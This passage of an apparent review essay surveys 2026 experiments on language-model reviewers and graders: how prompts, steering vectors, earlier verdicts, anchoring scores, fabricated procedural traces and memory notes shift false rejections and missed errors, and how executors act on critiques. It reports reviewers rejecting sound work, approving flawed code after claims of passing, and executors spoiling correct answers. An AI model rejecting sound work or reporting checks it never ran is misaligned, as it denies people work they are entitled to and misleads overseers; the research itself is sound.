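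The formula made the models wrongly exclude about 10 more relevant papers on average, on top of the 212 they already excluded. Average precision (the share of kept papers that were relevant) also fell slightly.

Huotala and colleagues measured both kinds of error, and the averages hide two different effects. The reported recall and precision imply that GPT-5.5 excluded about 20 more relevant papers under the formula but kept roughly 25 fewer irrelevant ones. Its *d'* hardly changed, so it had only become stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro excluded a few more relevant papers and kept about a dozen more irrelevant ones, so it got worse at telling them apart. GLM 5.1 and Grok 4.20 Beta also made more errors of both kinds. Kimi K2.6 was the only model that excluded fewer relevant papers under the formula.

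Huotala and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a model making its own overall decision can weigh the criteria against one another. It might include a paper that plainly belongs in the review despite a doubtful answer on a minor criterion, whereas under the formula a single wrong answer excludes it. The comparison is confounded, though, because the second version also had reworded instructions and a new output format.

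The effect was about three percentage points among the relevant papers, also much smaller than the ten-check calculation might suggest. My guess is that the overall decisions in the first version already followed the criteria fairly closely, so the formula changed few verdicts.

Some criteria, such as the year or venue of publication, can't be judged from an abstract, and a model that answers "not met" because it lacks evidence will exclude the paper. Huotala and colleagues removed criteria like these from seven of the reviews, expanded abbreviations, split compound rules and reworded negative criteria as positive ones. Recall improved slightly. Splitting a compound rule makes each judgement easier but adds another one that can go wrong, which may offset part of the benefit.

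It is hard to say how far the criteria themselves cause the errors. On the full set of 34,528 papers, the share of relevant papers wrongly excluded varied more between reviews (18% to 85%) than between models (34% to 58%). Unclear criteria could explain part of the variation between reviews, but the reviews also differed in their papers and in who labelled them.

Judging criteria separately can be more accurate than judging them together. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models grade answers to medical and science questions against rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should contain. The models judged the items either one per call or all in one call. Judging them all in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more lenient, so that it credited more of the items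 the answers satisfied but also more of those they didn't. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Separate judgements were generally more accurate there, at least when measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. The rubric also combines them differently, by adding up the weights of the satisfied items, so one wrong judgement loses some points instead of the whole approval. This suits a score better than a verdict, because a serious defect also loses only its own points unless the rubric gives it enough weight to make the total very low.

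### Instructions to be strict or lenient

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much evidence a model was told to require before counting a rubric item as satisfied. Under the conservative instruction, the model should accept only what is "directly observable in the response" and treat anything indirect or ambiguous as missing. Under the permissive one, it should also accept what the response as a whole reasonably supports, and should not require details that the item doesn't ask for. The neutral version adds no further instruction.

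If an item requires the answer to tell an unconscious person's companion to get that person to hospital, and the answer says to call an ambulance, a conservative grader could fail the answer because it never mentions a hospital. A permissive grader would presumably pass it. The last part of the permissive instruction directly addresses what Jin and Chen call added requirements.

The outcome measure was the share of verdicts that stayed the same under all three instructions. Asking for the verdict before the critique rather than after it made verdicts more stable in most settings, and judging all the items in one call made verdicts less stable in six of eight settings. Scores from 0 to 10 also looked more stable than true-or-false verdicts, but part of that difference may come from how the measure is calculated, because a one-point change in a score counts only a tenth as much as a flipped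 verdict.

Stability doesn't show which instruction gave the right verdicts, because a model that approved everything would be perfectly stable. Without the rates of false approvals and false rejections under each instruction, the experiment can't distinguish a shift in the approval threshold from a change in how well the model tells good work from bad.

Trębacz and colleagues varied the guidelines they gave OpenAI's code reviewer, from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing "as many findings as possible". With looser guidelines, the reviewer found more of the real bugs, but a smaller share of its findings were right, as happens when a reviewer lowers its threshold for reporting. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole repository, did better than GPT-5 on both measures, which a change in threshold alone can't achieve.

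The sweep measured recall and the precision of findings, but not how often the reviewer rejected a sound change. The strict guideline also combines two requirements. "Critical" excludes nitpicks, even those the reviewer is sure of, and "certain" excludes doubtful claims, even those that would be serious if true. A team that wants fewer nitpicks but still wants to hear about a possible security hole would need only the "critical" requirement, and the sweep doesn't show the effect of either requirement alone.

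In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) prompted for toughness more directly. They had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 submissions to the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They told the model to apply a critical standard, partly on the grounds that people who use a model to help with a review want a full list of shortcomings so that they look thorough, which is close to telling it to criticize performatively. To guard against arbitrary scores, they included in the prompt a reference paper for each score, one that every human reviewer had given exactly that score.

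GPT-5-mini still rated the weaker papers higher than the human reviewers had, but its ratings of the stronger papers were closer to theirs. Asking for criticism evidently doesn't guarantee a harsh verdict, perhaps because a model can list plenty of weaknesses and then give a favorable score. Zhu and colleagues also found the ratings highly sensitive to the reviewing stance set in the prompt.

These results provide little information about either error rate, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted. The inflation also does not necessarily mean that the model was lenient. Papers selected for their low human scores include some that happened to get harsh reviewers, so a second score from anyone would tend to be higher.

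### Stressing the cost of one error

An instruction can also mention the stakes without changing the standard. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether C and C++ snippets were safe or vulnerable. Half of the 870 snippets had a known vulnerability, and the other half were their harmless counterparts.

One prompt opened with a statement that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays from false alarms. Another included a warning that failing to identify vulnerable code can lead to a security breach. A neutral prompt included neither. Each cell gives the false rejection rate (the share of harmless snippets the model flagged), then the detection rate, both in percent.

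| | Neutral | Benefit of passing safe code | Cost of missing a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91 / 91 | 57 / 54 | 87 / 90 |
| Llama 3.3 | 49 / 52 | 7 / 11 | 44 / 46 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 83 / 82 | 43 / 51 | 70 / 81 |
| GPT 5.2 | 86 / 90 | 67 / 69 | 89 / 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 / 73 | 49 / 53 | 67 / 67 |

The sentence about the benefit of passing safe code cut detection by an average of 25 percentage points across the eight models. The warning about breaches changed average detection by less than one point. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with the danger of a breach, so the warning adds nothing new, whereas keeping development moving is an extra reason to pass code.

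They treat the response as a cognitive bias. That seems a little harsh, because a reviewer told that false alarms are harmful ought to raise its threshold for reporting a problem, as the cost formula of Trębacz and colleagues implies. The size of the response is harder to defend, because the sentence gives no figures, yet it raised the share of vulnerabilities that Llama 3.3 missed from 48% to 89%.

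Another pair of prompts changed the task itself. Asking models to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines lowered detection by 3.5 points on average, and asking them to identify potential violations raised it by 16. With the second wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of the vulnerable snippets, but also about 92% of the harmless ones.

The two wordings also differed in which vulnerabilities they affected. Looking for violations helped most with flaws that take some reasoning to find, such as a division by zero, and less with those that have obvious surface signs, which the models mostly flagged anyway. The sentence about the benefit of passing safe code reduced flagging of both kinds by similar amounts. The reviewer therefore missed more of the obvious flaws too, whereas one might hope a more lenient reviewer would drop only its weakest objections.

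This study reports both error rates. Over 48 comparisons, which also include prompts about the code's author and about earlier checks, detection and false rejections rose and fell together, with a 0.99-point change in false rejections for each one-point change in detection. The models became more or less willing to say "vulnerable" without getting better at finding vulnerabilities, which Shahriar and colleagues compare to turning a volume knob.

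Under the neutral prompt, the models could barely tell harmless code from vulnerable code, with *d'* working out below 0.6 for every model and close to zero for several. A reviewer that can't tell them apart has to flag both at about the same rate whatever the prompt, so the two rates were almost bound to move together. The experiment is good evidence that one sentence can shift the threshold a long way, but weaker evidence that wording leaves discrimination unchanged in a reviewer that can tell the two apart. The output format may have contributed to the poor discrimination, since it required the verdict straight away and limited the explanation to ten words.

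### Changing strictness inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's strictness without rewording the prompt. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, as it processes text, and researchers can shift the model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to that list. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses one vector for strictness and another for leniency, applying them to Qwen3-8B on the Math subset of ProcessBench, the collection of step-by-step solutions described earlier.

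At the most effective setting, the strict vector reduced under-critical mistakes, in which the model misses an error, by 33.3%. The lenient vector reduced over-critical mistakes, in which it objects to sound work, by 56.5%. The effect changed smoothly with how strongly the vector was applied and was concentrated around layer 22. This fits the idea that a reviewer has something like an adjustable threshold, separate from the criteria in its prompt.

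Each of those figures counts only the error that the vector was supposed to reduce, so they can't show that discrimination improved. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it. Because the response is smooth, users who do have access, and enough labelled examples to measure both errors, could adjust the vector's strength until the balance reflected how much each error matters to them. That is difficult to do by choosing between phrases such as "critical" and "as many as possible".

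## Experiments that change what the reviewer has seen or been told

Before reading the work, a reviewer may have read its own review of the previous change, a score from an earlier round, the author's account of how carefully they checked, or a note saved weeks ago. This material doesn't change the work or the approval criteria, but it can make approval more or less likely, usually without anyone intending it to.

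### An earlier audit and repair

In many pipelines, a model audits a piece of work, then the same model or another one repairs whatever the audit flagged. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether one such cycle changes the next audit. They took 929 correct ProcessBench solutions and 929 faulty ones from the same sources in the same proportions. The runs with added context used 465 of the correct solutions and all the faulty ones.

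Each of the three models first audited and repaired 50 other solutions, and the researchers saved these exchanges. In the test, a model received one of its own saved exchanges followed by a request to audit a new solution. The request was identical whatever came before it. The model answered it eight times with some randomness, because a single deterministic answer would hide a small change in how likely it was to object. The researchers repeated the experiment with five wordings of the audit instruction.

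Any earlier exchange makes the context longer, which might itself affect the results. As a control, the models also saw filler, an exchange of the same length about a task other than auditing. With the main wording, the filler changed the false rejection rate by less than two percentage points on every model. The audit and repair lowered that rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the filler, across all 15 combinations of model and wording.

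The table shows results for the main wording, first with no earlier exchange and then after an audit and repair. Rates are in percent, and *d'* and *c* are calculated from them.

| | False rejection rate | Detection rate | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5 → 15.7 | 90.8 → 90.5 | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2 → 19.7 | 90.1 → 88.5 | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
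| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1 → 62.6 | 96.9 → 95.7 | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The threshold *c* moved towards approval in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. No change in *d'* was significant after the same correction, but the test for *d'* is half as sensitive because the same sampling noise is twice as large in *d'* as in *c*. Thirteen of the 15 estimated changes in *d'* were slightly positive, so the models may have become a little more discriminating, by less than this experiment could detect.

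Whether the shift is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 1,000 correct and 1,000 faulty solutions, Ministral would reject 65 fewer correct ones and approve 12 more faulty ones. That is a gain unless a false approval does more than about five times as much harm as a false rejection. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures are 35 and 16, so the threshold is only about twice as much harm.

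On Ministral, at least, most of the objections that disappeared were bad. Objections alleging an arithmetic or algebraic error made up 97% of the reduction, and the hand check described earlier found none of these defensible.

With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models made far fewer false rejections to begin with. The earlier audit and repair still removed a similar fraction of them, which amounted to a little over one point compared with the filler. Again *c* moved and *d'* did not, but balanced accuracy no longer rose, because the shift towards approval had fewer false objections to remove.

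The effect doesn't extend to every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri kept only models whose false rejection rate changed with explicit instructions about strictness, which excluded two Gemma models. On one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the audit and repair raised false rejections by 1.6 points. They tested no closed models.

Telling a model about a future repair can also have a different effect from having it complete one. On Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers compared a prompt saying that the model would repair the work only if it reported an error with one saying that it would repair the work regardless. The false rejection rate was about three points higher with the conditional prompt, whereas a model trying to avoid work would have objected less. Jin and Chen's full prompt also asks for a fix only after a rejection, which may partly explain why it led to so many false rejections.

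### A run of earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a reviewer that has just said "no" several times judges the next item differently. This matters because reviewing many items in one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one for each. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals. They saw each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

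On average, a history of earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points towards the majority answer in that history. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items where a model's answers already varied as on items where it always gave the same answer. A history of mostly "no" had about one and a half times the effect of a history of mostly "yes", and even an evenly split history made "no" slightly more likely.

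These figures describe drift rather than false rejections, because many of the items have no agreed right answer. Five outside annotators often disagreed about which pieces of code were clearly good, clearly bad or borderline. The size of the drift is also uncertain, because Temkit couldn't classify 7% of the replies as yes or no. Depending on what those replies meant, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the measured one.

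Ministral wrongly rejected fewer solutions after an audit that had reported an error. If reviewers drifted towards their earlier verdicts, it should have rejected more. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this by giving the models audits and repairs of solutions that really were faulty. These lowered Ministral's false rejection rate by 4.1 to 5.9 points more than the ordinary exchanges did, depending on the wording. In the ordinary exchanges, Ministral had wrongly reported an error in 33 of its 50 saved audits. After those 33, its false rejection rate was 10 points lower than with no earlier exchange, while after the other 17 it hardly changed.

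The results from the two Qwen models are inconclusive. Of Qwen3.6-27B's 50 supposed repairs, 37 ended with a statement that the solution was correct, so its context seldom contained a clear report of an error, and the faulty solutions made no extra difference. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the faulty solutions made a clear difference with only one of the five wordings.

Nobody has shown why Ministral became more lenient. The repaired solution can't be the reason, because the effect was just as large when the model restated its audit instead of making a repair. The leniency is consistent with a contrast effect, in which a correct solution looks better after one with a real mistake. Mazaheri and Mazaheri say the cause could also be a changed expectation of how common errors are, or the differences in content and difficulty between the faulty solutions and the ordinary ones.

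The two experiments might also measure different things. Temkit's models saw at least five short answers, mostly the same, and a model can continue that pattern. One long audit gives a model little pattern to continue, and Temkit did not test fewer than five answers.

Temkit's paper also contains a discrepancy that bears on the conflict. Its formula gives a positive score when a model moves towards the majority of its history, but Temkit describes the negative average score as a move towards the majority. The rest of the paper treats negative scores the same way, so the mistake is probably in the formula. If the description is wrong instead, the models moved away from their earlier verdicts, much as Ministral did.

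Temkit mainly recommends a fresh context for every item, which avoids drift in either direction. Where that costs too much, it suggests mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail, while still expecting some drift towards "no".

### A low score from an earlier round

An earlier verdict may concern the same work, as when an author revises and resubmits a rejected draft. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition the model saw only the text. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score below 4. The researchers had picked that score at random, but the model could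 not know this.

Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for the same texts fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, while the rates for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible score. The presence of a low score from a previous reviewer changed these probabilities a lot, while its value changed them little. Such a score is normally some evidence that a text is weak, but a model that used it as evidence should react more to a 0.5 than to a 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded mainly to the information that the text had failed before.

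The experiment included no earlier scores above the acceptance mark, so it can't show whether a previous pass makes a model lenient. It also doesn't give a false rejection rate, because nobody established which of the 20 texts deserved a 4. In a separate test on a company's classification data, where people had supplied the right labels, showing a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of correct judgements to that label.

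Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both step-by-step reasoning and a warning to disregard the earlier score on the scoring task. Neither reduced the overall effect, though the warning improved accuracy on the company's data. Leaving the first score out of the prompt would be a better way to get an independent second opinion.

### An account of careful checking

AI agents often deliver their work with a procedural trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. Chen and colleagues found no sign that a confident trace leads reviewers to approve bad work, but some reviewers rejected more good work when given one.

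Each of their 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as budget, food and service. The reviewer saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and another model's recommendation, which either met every criterion or broke exactly one. One excerpt always revealed the violation. In one task, the wrong recommendation was a restaurant whose excerpt described an "$80 substandard meal for two".

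The recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed trace that went through every criterion, or a longer one that also described re-examining one criterion. In the defective recommendations, that was the criterion the restaurant failed. All the traces came from templates, so the checks they described had never happened. Chen and colleagues also varied whether each excerpt was labelled with its restaurant's name. With five reviewers and three runs of each case, there were 4,560 judgements.

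The reviewers rejected over 99% of the defective recommendations at every level of trace, including the level with the false claim. Of these rejections, 98.1% named the criterion that the restaurant failed.

The table shows how often the reviewers rejected correct recommendations, in percent, first without a trace and then with the most elaborate one.

| | Excerpts without restaurant names | Excerpts with restaurant names |
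|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 → 96 | 25 → 65 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53 → 75 | 26 → 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 → 58 | 5 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22 → 30 and 26 → 37 | no clear change |

Without restaurant names, the average threshold *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while *d'* stayed between 2.3 and 2.7. These *d'* values are rough because the reviewers missed no errors with the two longest traces, so the correction for extreme rates largely determines *d'* there. The practical drawback is clearer, since Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worth using only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

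Length alone doesn't explain the effect. Most of the increase in false rejections came between the short summary and the detailed trace, and the longest trace didn't increase them further. Adding restaurant names also greatly reduced false rejections without changing the trace.

Two models sorted the 934 reasons for wrong rejections, and two people who checked a sample of 103 agreed well with the models. When the excerpts had no restaurant names, about 60% of the reasons were that the reviewer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Another 29% mistakenly cited evidence against the recommendation, and about 11% were over-skepticism, where the reviewer objected only that nothing confirmed a criterion.

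Adding restaurant names eliminated the roughly 355 complaints about unidentified restaurants, but total false rejections fell by only 250, from 592 to 342. Rejections for over-skepticism rose from about 60 to about 170, around half of those that remained. In many cases, the reviewers seem to have reached the same verdict as before and given a different reason for it.

Some of these rejections were reasonable. The prompt told the reviewers to verify claims against the evidence before deciding, and without names they could not match any excerpt to a restaurant. A careful person might also have refused to approve. The effect of the trace when the names are included is harder to defend, because the trace adds no evidence against the restaurant.

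The reviewers' confidence scores would help some teams more than others. Gemma's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it rightly accepted a recommendation and 76 when it wrongly rejected one, so a cut-off could remove some of its wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B, which rejected the most correct work, averaged 95 and 94, so no cut-off would help much.

### A claim that the work has already passed

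*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) found that claims of earlier checking had the opposite effect. A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as an overlong method or a class that does too much, in code that may still work well. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rated the severity of four kinds of smell in code samples, and about 18% of the samples had a smell. One prompt stated that a static analysis tool, which checks code without running it, had given no warnings.

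After that claim, the models detected at most 18% of the cases of any of the four code smells. Qwen detected none of the overlong methods, and Llama detected 4%. Neither detected any case of "feature envy", where a method relies too heavily on another class's data.

However, the prompt also said that the smell was "definitely absent" and asked the model to assign a severity of "none", so a model could score badly just by following instructions. Two other prompts help to separate the effect of the reported test result from the effect of the instruction. One said that the code followed good design principles and the other that the user was completely confident in it, and both also asked for "none". Llama still found 58% and 50% of the overlong methods with these prompts, respectively, compared with 4% when the prompt mentioned the tool. The reported test result therefore probably had some effect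 of its own, at least for that model and that smell.

As a remedy, Fahad and colleagues had the models treat the user's statement as an unverified claim, look for specific signs of the smell in the code, and rate its severity by how many they found. Detection rose to between 35% and 63%, but precision was uneven. When Qwen reported a "data class", a class that holds data but does little with it, it was right only 18% of the time. Nearly a fifth of the samples had that smell, so flagging code at random would have done about as well. The revised prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

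It is not clear why a claim of earlier checking silenced these reviewers when it made several of the reviewers Chen and colleagues tested more suspicious. The claim in the code experiment was about an outside tool, while the restaurant traces came from the model whose work was under review, and a reviewer has good reason to trust the tool more. Chen and colleagues also told their reviewers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and never asked them to approve. The code experiment also used much smaller models. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give the same reviewers the same tasks and vary the source of the claim and the request for approval independently.

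### A remembered request for strictness

Assistants with persistent memory save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. *The Memory Trap* tests what happens when such a note records a wish for tougher feedback. In each of ten opening messages, a user described a setback, such as failing an exam, after getting feedback that did not point out their errors. The user complained of being reassured instead of corrected, and the model wrote a note about them. In a new session, the note loaded automatically and the user asked for brief comments on an argument. The test used 40 arguments, all of which were sound according to two models that had each judged them several times.

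Without a note, the five Claude models asserted a flaw in at most 4% of the sound arguments. With a note, the rate was 64.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 45.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rate also rose a great deal for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures exclude reviews that only raised doubts. The notes had only a slight effect on GPT-5.6, the one model from another company.

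The notes also lowered grades on mathematical proofs, where human graders had set the standard. Olympiad graders had given one proof full marks, and Sonnet 4.6 marked it correct in all ten attempts without a note. With notes from ten different sessions, it marked the proof down six times. One of these reviews objected that the proof never established a lower bound, which it called the "load-bearing half" of the argument, but the argument depended on the upper bound, which the proof did supply. In an attempt without a note, the model had worked out the missing lower bound itself and marked the proof correct.

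These users had asked for strict feedback, and about 92% of the notes included an explicit rule for judging their work, so they arguably wanted the models to apply a stricter standard to a later argument. That might justify a complaint about vague evidence, but it can't justify calling sound reasoning fallacious or misidentifying the step on which a proof depends.

Notes can also make a model more lenient. When the user had asked for kindness after a painful event, Opus 4.7 failed to point out the error in 21.8% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%. The paper reports the effect of the strict notes only on sound and nearly sound work, so readers can't tell whether those notes also helped the models find more real errors.

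*The Memory Trap* proposes several remedies but doesn't test any of them on false criticism. Developers could store each memory with its scope, train models to record the occasion on which a user made a request, or train them to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions. Better wording of the notes may not be enough. In the paper's experiments on a different problem, where notes led agents to take risky actions without asking, notes with a fairly narrow scope had nearly as much effect as the broadest ones.

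### Conflicts between the results

In most of these results, reviewers leaned towards the verdict their context suggested. They raised more objections after earlier rejections, a low score or a request for strictness, and fewer after a reported pass. There were two exceptions, and no published experiment explains both. Ministral raised fewer objections after an audit that had found an error, and three of the reviewers in the restaurant experiment raised more after reading that everything was fine.

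The results for code are also inconsistent. Code was the most affected of Temkit's three subjects, but Kapetanovic and colleagues found the smallest effect on their code-review texts, with an average drop of 0.05 points on the five-point scale, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other kinds of text. The difference could be due to the number of earlier verdicts, the models, or whether the reviewer gave a yes-or-no answer or a score.

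A model that resists one kind of context can still be swayed by another. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the steadiest reviewers in the restaurant experiment, where the most elaborate trace raised its false rejection rate by at most 11 points. But a note that one user wanted tougher feedback raised the share of sound arguments the model criticised from about 1% to 60%.

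## Experiments in which the objections are acted on

A wrong objection does little harm if nobody acts on it, but in many systems another model acts on it straight away. An executor model produces the work, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and the executor revises rejected work in response to the review. Researchers can check the work before and after each revision to see what effect the rejection had.

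A revision made in response to an objection can have four outcomes. A repair turns wrong work into correct work, and damage does the reverse. The revision can also leave the result unchanged or replace one wrong answer with another. In the delivery example, a reviewer that wrongly reports a boundary error might lead the executor to restore `total > 50`, which is damage. If the executor instead checks the boundary and keeps its line, the false rejection only wastes time.

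*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the net effect. As before, let *b* be the share of work that starts out defective, *H* the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate. Let *r* be the share of right rejections that end in a repair, and *s* the share of false rejections that end in damage. The share of correct work then changes by

$$bHr - (1-b)Fs$$

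A reviewer with a high detection rate can therefore achieve little if *r* is low, and a high false rejection rate does no visible harm if *s* is low. In that study, the model received the correct value from a reference source along with the objection, and it repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. Repair is harder for an executor that gets only another model's critique.

### Two reviewers for the same answers

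Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured all of these quantities on 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Different reviewers, including Gemini itself and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the reference answers. Gemini revised its solution once after each rejection.

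| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) |
| Repair | 9 | 12 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 |
| One wrong answer exchanged for another | 23 | 12 |
| No change to a wrong answer | 9 | 3 |
| No change to a correct answer | 15 | 1 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

Self-review caught many more errors but led to fewer repairs. The rise in accuracy from 52% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer is statistically clear, but the rise to 58% with self-review could be chance. The difference between the two final accuracies could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that review by gpt-oss-20b leads to more correct answers than self-review. The reviewers did differ greatly in false rejections. Gemini rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b approved, while gpt-oss-20b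 rejected none that Gemini approved.

A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected two answers and Gemini changed neither, so the review doubled token use with no benefit. In ProcessBench, the same Llama model had rejected over 90% of correct solutions, so the prompt probably explains much of why it approved so many answers here. Tanveer found that it returned mostly empty text under an earlier, longer prompt.

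The false rejection rate of gpt-oss-20b may be higher than the measured 2%, because 16% of its reviews were unparseable and counted as approvals. In a first run, a limit on tokens per minute had cut off many of its reviews, so Tanveer showed all the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, but some reviews still could not be parsed. Tanveer points out that counting these as approvals can only lower the measured detection rate, but it can only lower the measured false rejection rate too. If about eight of the 16 unparseable reviews concerned correct answers and all eight would have been rejections, the false rejection rate would be 17%, which is still half the rate for self-review.

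There was also only one reviewer of each kind. The better results might come from using a different model family, or gpt-oss-20b might be a better reviewer than Gemini. With one executor, one round of revision and 100 problems, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The 18 false rejections

After the 18 false rejections in self-review, Gemini kept its correct answer 15 times and changed it to a wrong one three times. One of the three was a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17. The reviewer used the nine-point circle to argue that the count must be smaller, and Gemini changed its answer to 7.

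The three wrong answers are less striking than they sound, because each problem has one correct number and any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. In code, an executor can comply with a needless objection and still have a working program. The 15 correct answers that survived a false rejection are more informative. Self-review damaged only three answers because the executor didn't follow most of the reviewer's bad advice, so someone who looked only at the damage would think the reviewer much safer than it was. If Gemini had changed its answer after all 18 false rejections, with the same nine repairs, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it had without any review.

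Tanveer calls this reluctance "revision inertia", but the executor changed its answer after 32 of the 41 right rejections and only 3 of the 18 false ones. Gemini may have recognized that the false critiques were wrong. Or it may have solved each problem again and, on the ones it could do, reached the same answer regardless of the critique. A control in which the executor revised its answer without any critique would help separate these explanations, and would show how many of the nine repairs came from having a second try.

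The formula gives a rough idea of when self-review would become harmful. In this experiment *r* is 9/41 and *s* is 3/18. If those rates and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, self-review would lower accuracy once the executor got more than about 76% of the problems right on its own. There would then be fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. If the executor always changed its answer after a false rejection, the break-even point would be about 35%.

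### Revisions that end in a wrong answer

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that, across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the changes models made to their answers ended in a wrong answer. This seems to count heavily against revision. In some tests, one model reviewed and revised its own answer. In others, three models saw one another's answers over five rounds and could change their own. The paper counts any change in the answer as a "detection", so the models didn't have to identify an error.

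Revisions raise accuracy when they correct more answers than they spoil. This can happen even if most changes end in a wrong answer, because many of those answers may have been wrong already. In Tanveer's experiment, half the changes made after gpt-oss-20b's reviews ended in a wrong answer, but accuracy rose by 12 points because none of those answers had been right before. Nilayam and colleagues' conclusion that extra rounds can't improve expected accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer therefore doesn't follow.

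Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a correct answer, which would make damage very rare, but their other figures don't fit this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it made 126 changes over three runs, and about 43 ended right. If almost none of the changes had spoiled a correct answer, accuracy should have risen by about seven percentage points. It fell by two, which implies that roughly 55 changes spoiled a correct answer. The researchers therefore probably have stronger evidence of damage than they claim, at least for models that review their own work.

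### Correct critiques that change nothing

A model that resists a reviewer's bad advice may also resist good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising gpt-oss-120b models on 4,181 olympiad problems. In a pipeline, a planner divided up the problem, an executor answered it and a reviewer sent back advice. In a group discussion, three models worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. Both systems could try again if an outside evaluator marked the answer wrong.

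| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| False alarms that left a correct answer unchanged | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had a more precise reviewer than the group but lower final accuracy. Its executor changed its answer after only a third of the useful critiques. The group changed its answer after nearly all of them, but it also gave up correct answers after 29% of false alarms, compared with 8% in the pipeline. On these problems, the additional errors the group fixed outnumbered the additional correct answers it gave up. With easier problems, where more first answers are right, the group could lose this advantage.

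The two systems differ in several ways at once, so Yang and colleagues also changed the pipeline alone. When they required the executor to acknowledge each critique in words, it followed fewer of them (18% instead of 34%) and accuracy fell to 82.5%. Evidently, an executor can acknowledge a critique without changing its answer. Putting the advice directly into the executor's working text raised accuracy above the original pipeline's, to 86.3%. Better uptake can't explain this gain, because the executor acted on only 23% of useful critiques, fewer than in the original pipeline. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, the pipeline's reviewer was again the more precise and its useful critiques again changed fewer answers, but the overall ranking of the systems changed.

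### Sound comments that led to broken code

Acting on an objection can do damage even when the objection is true. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a pipeline in which a separate model, the fixer, carries out the reviewer's comments. Imbue tested it on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems with hidden tests.

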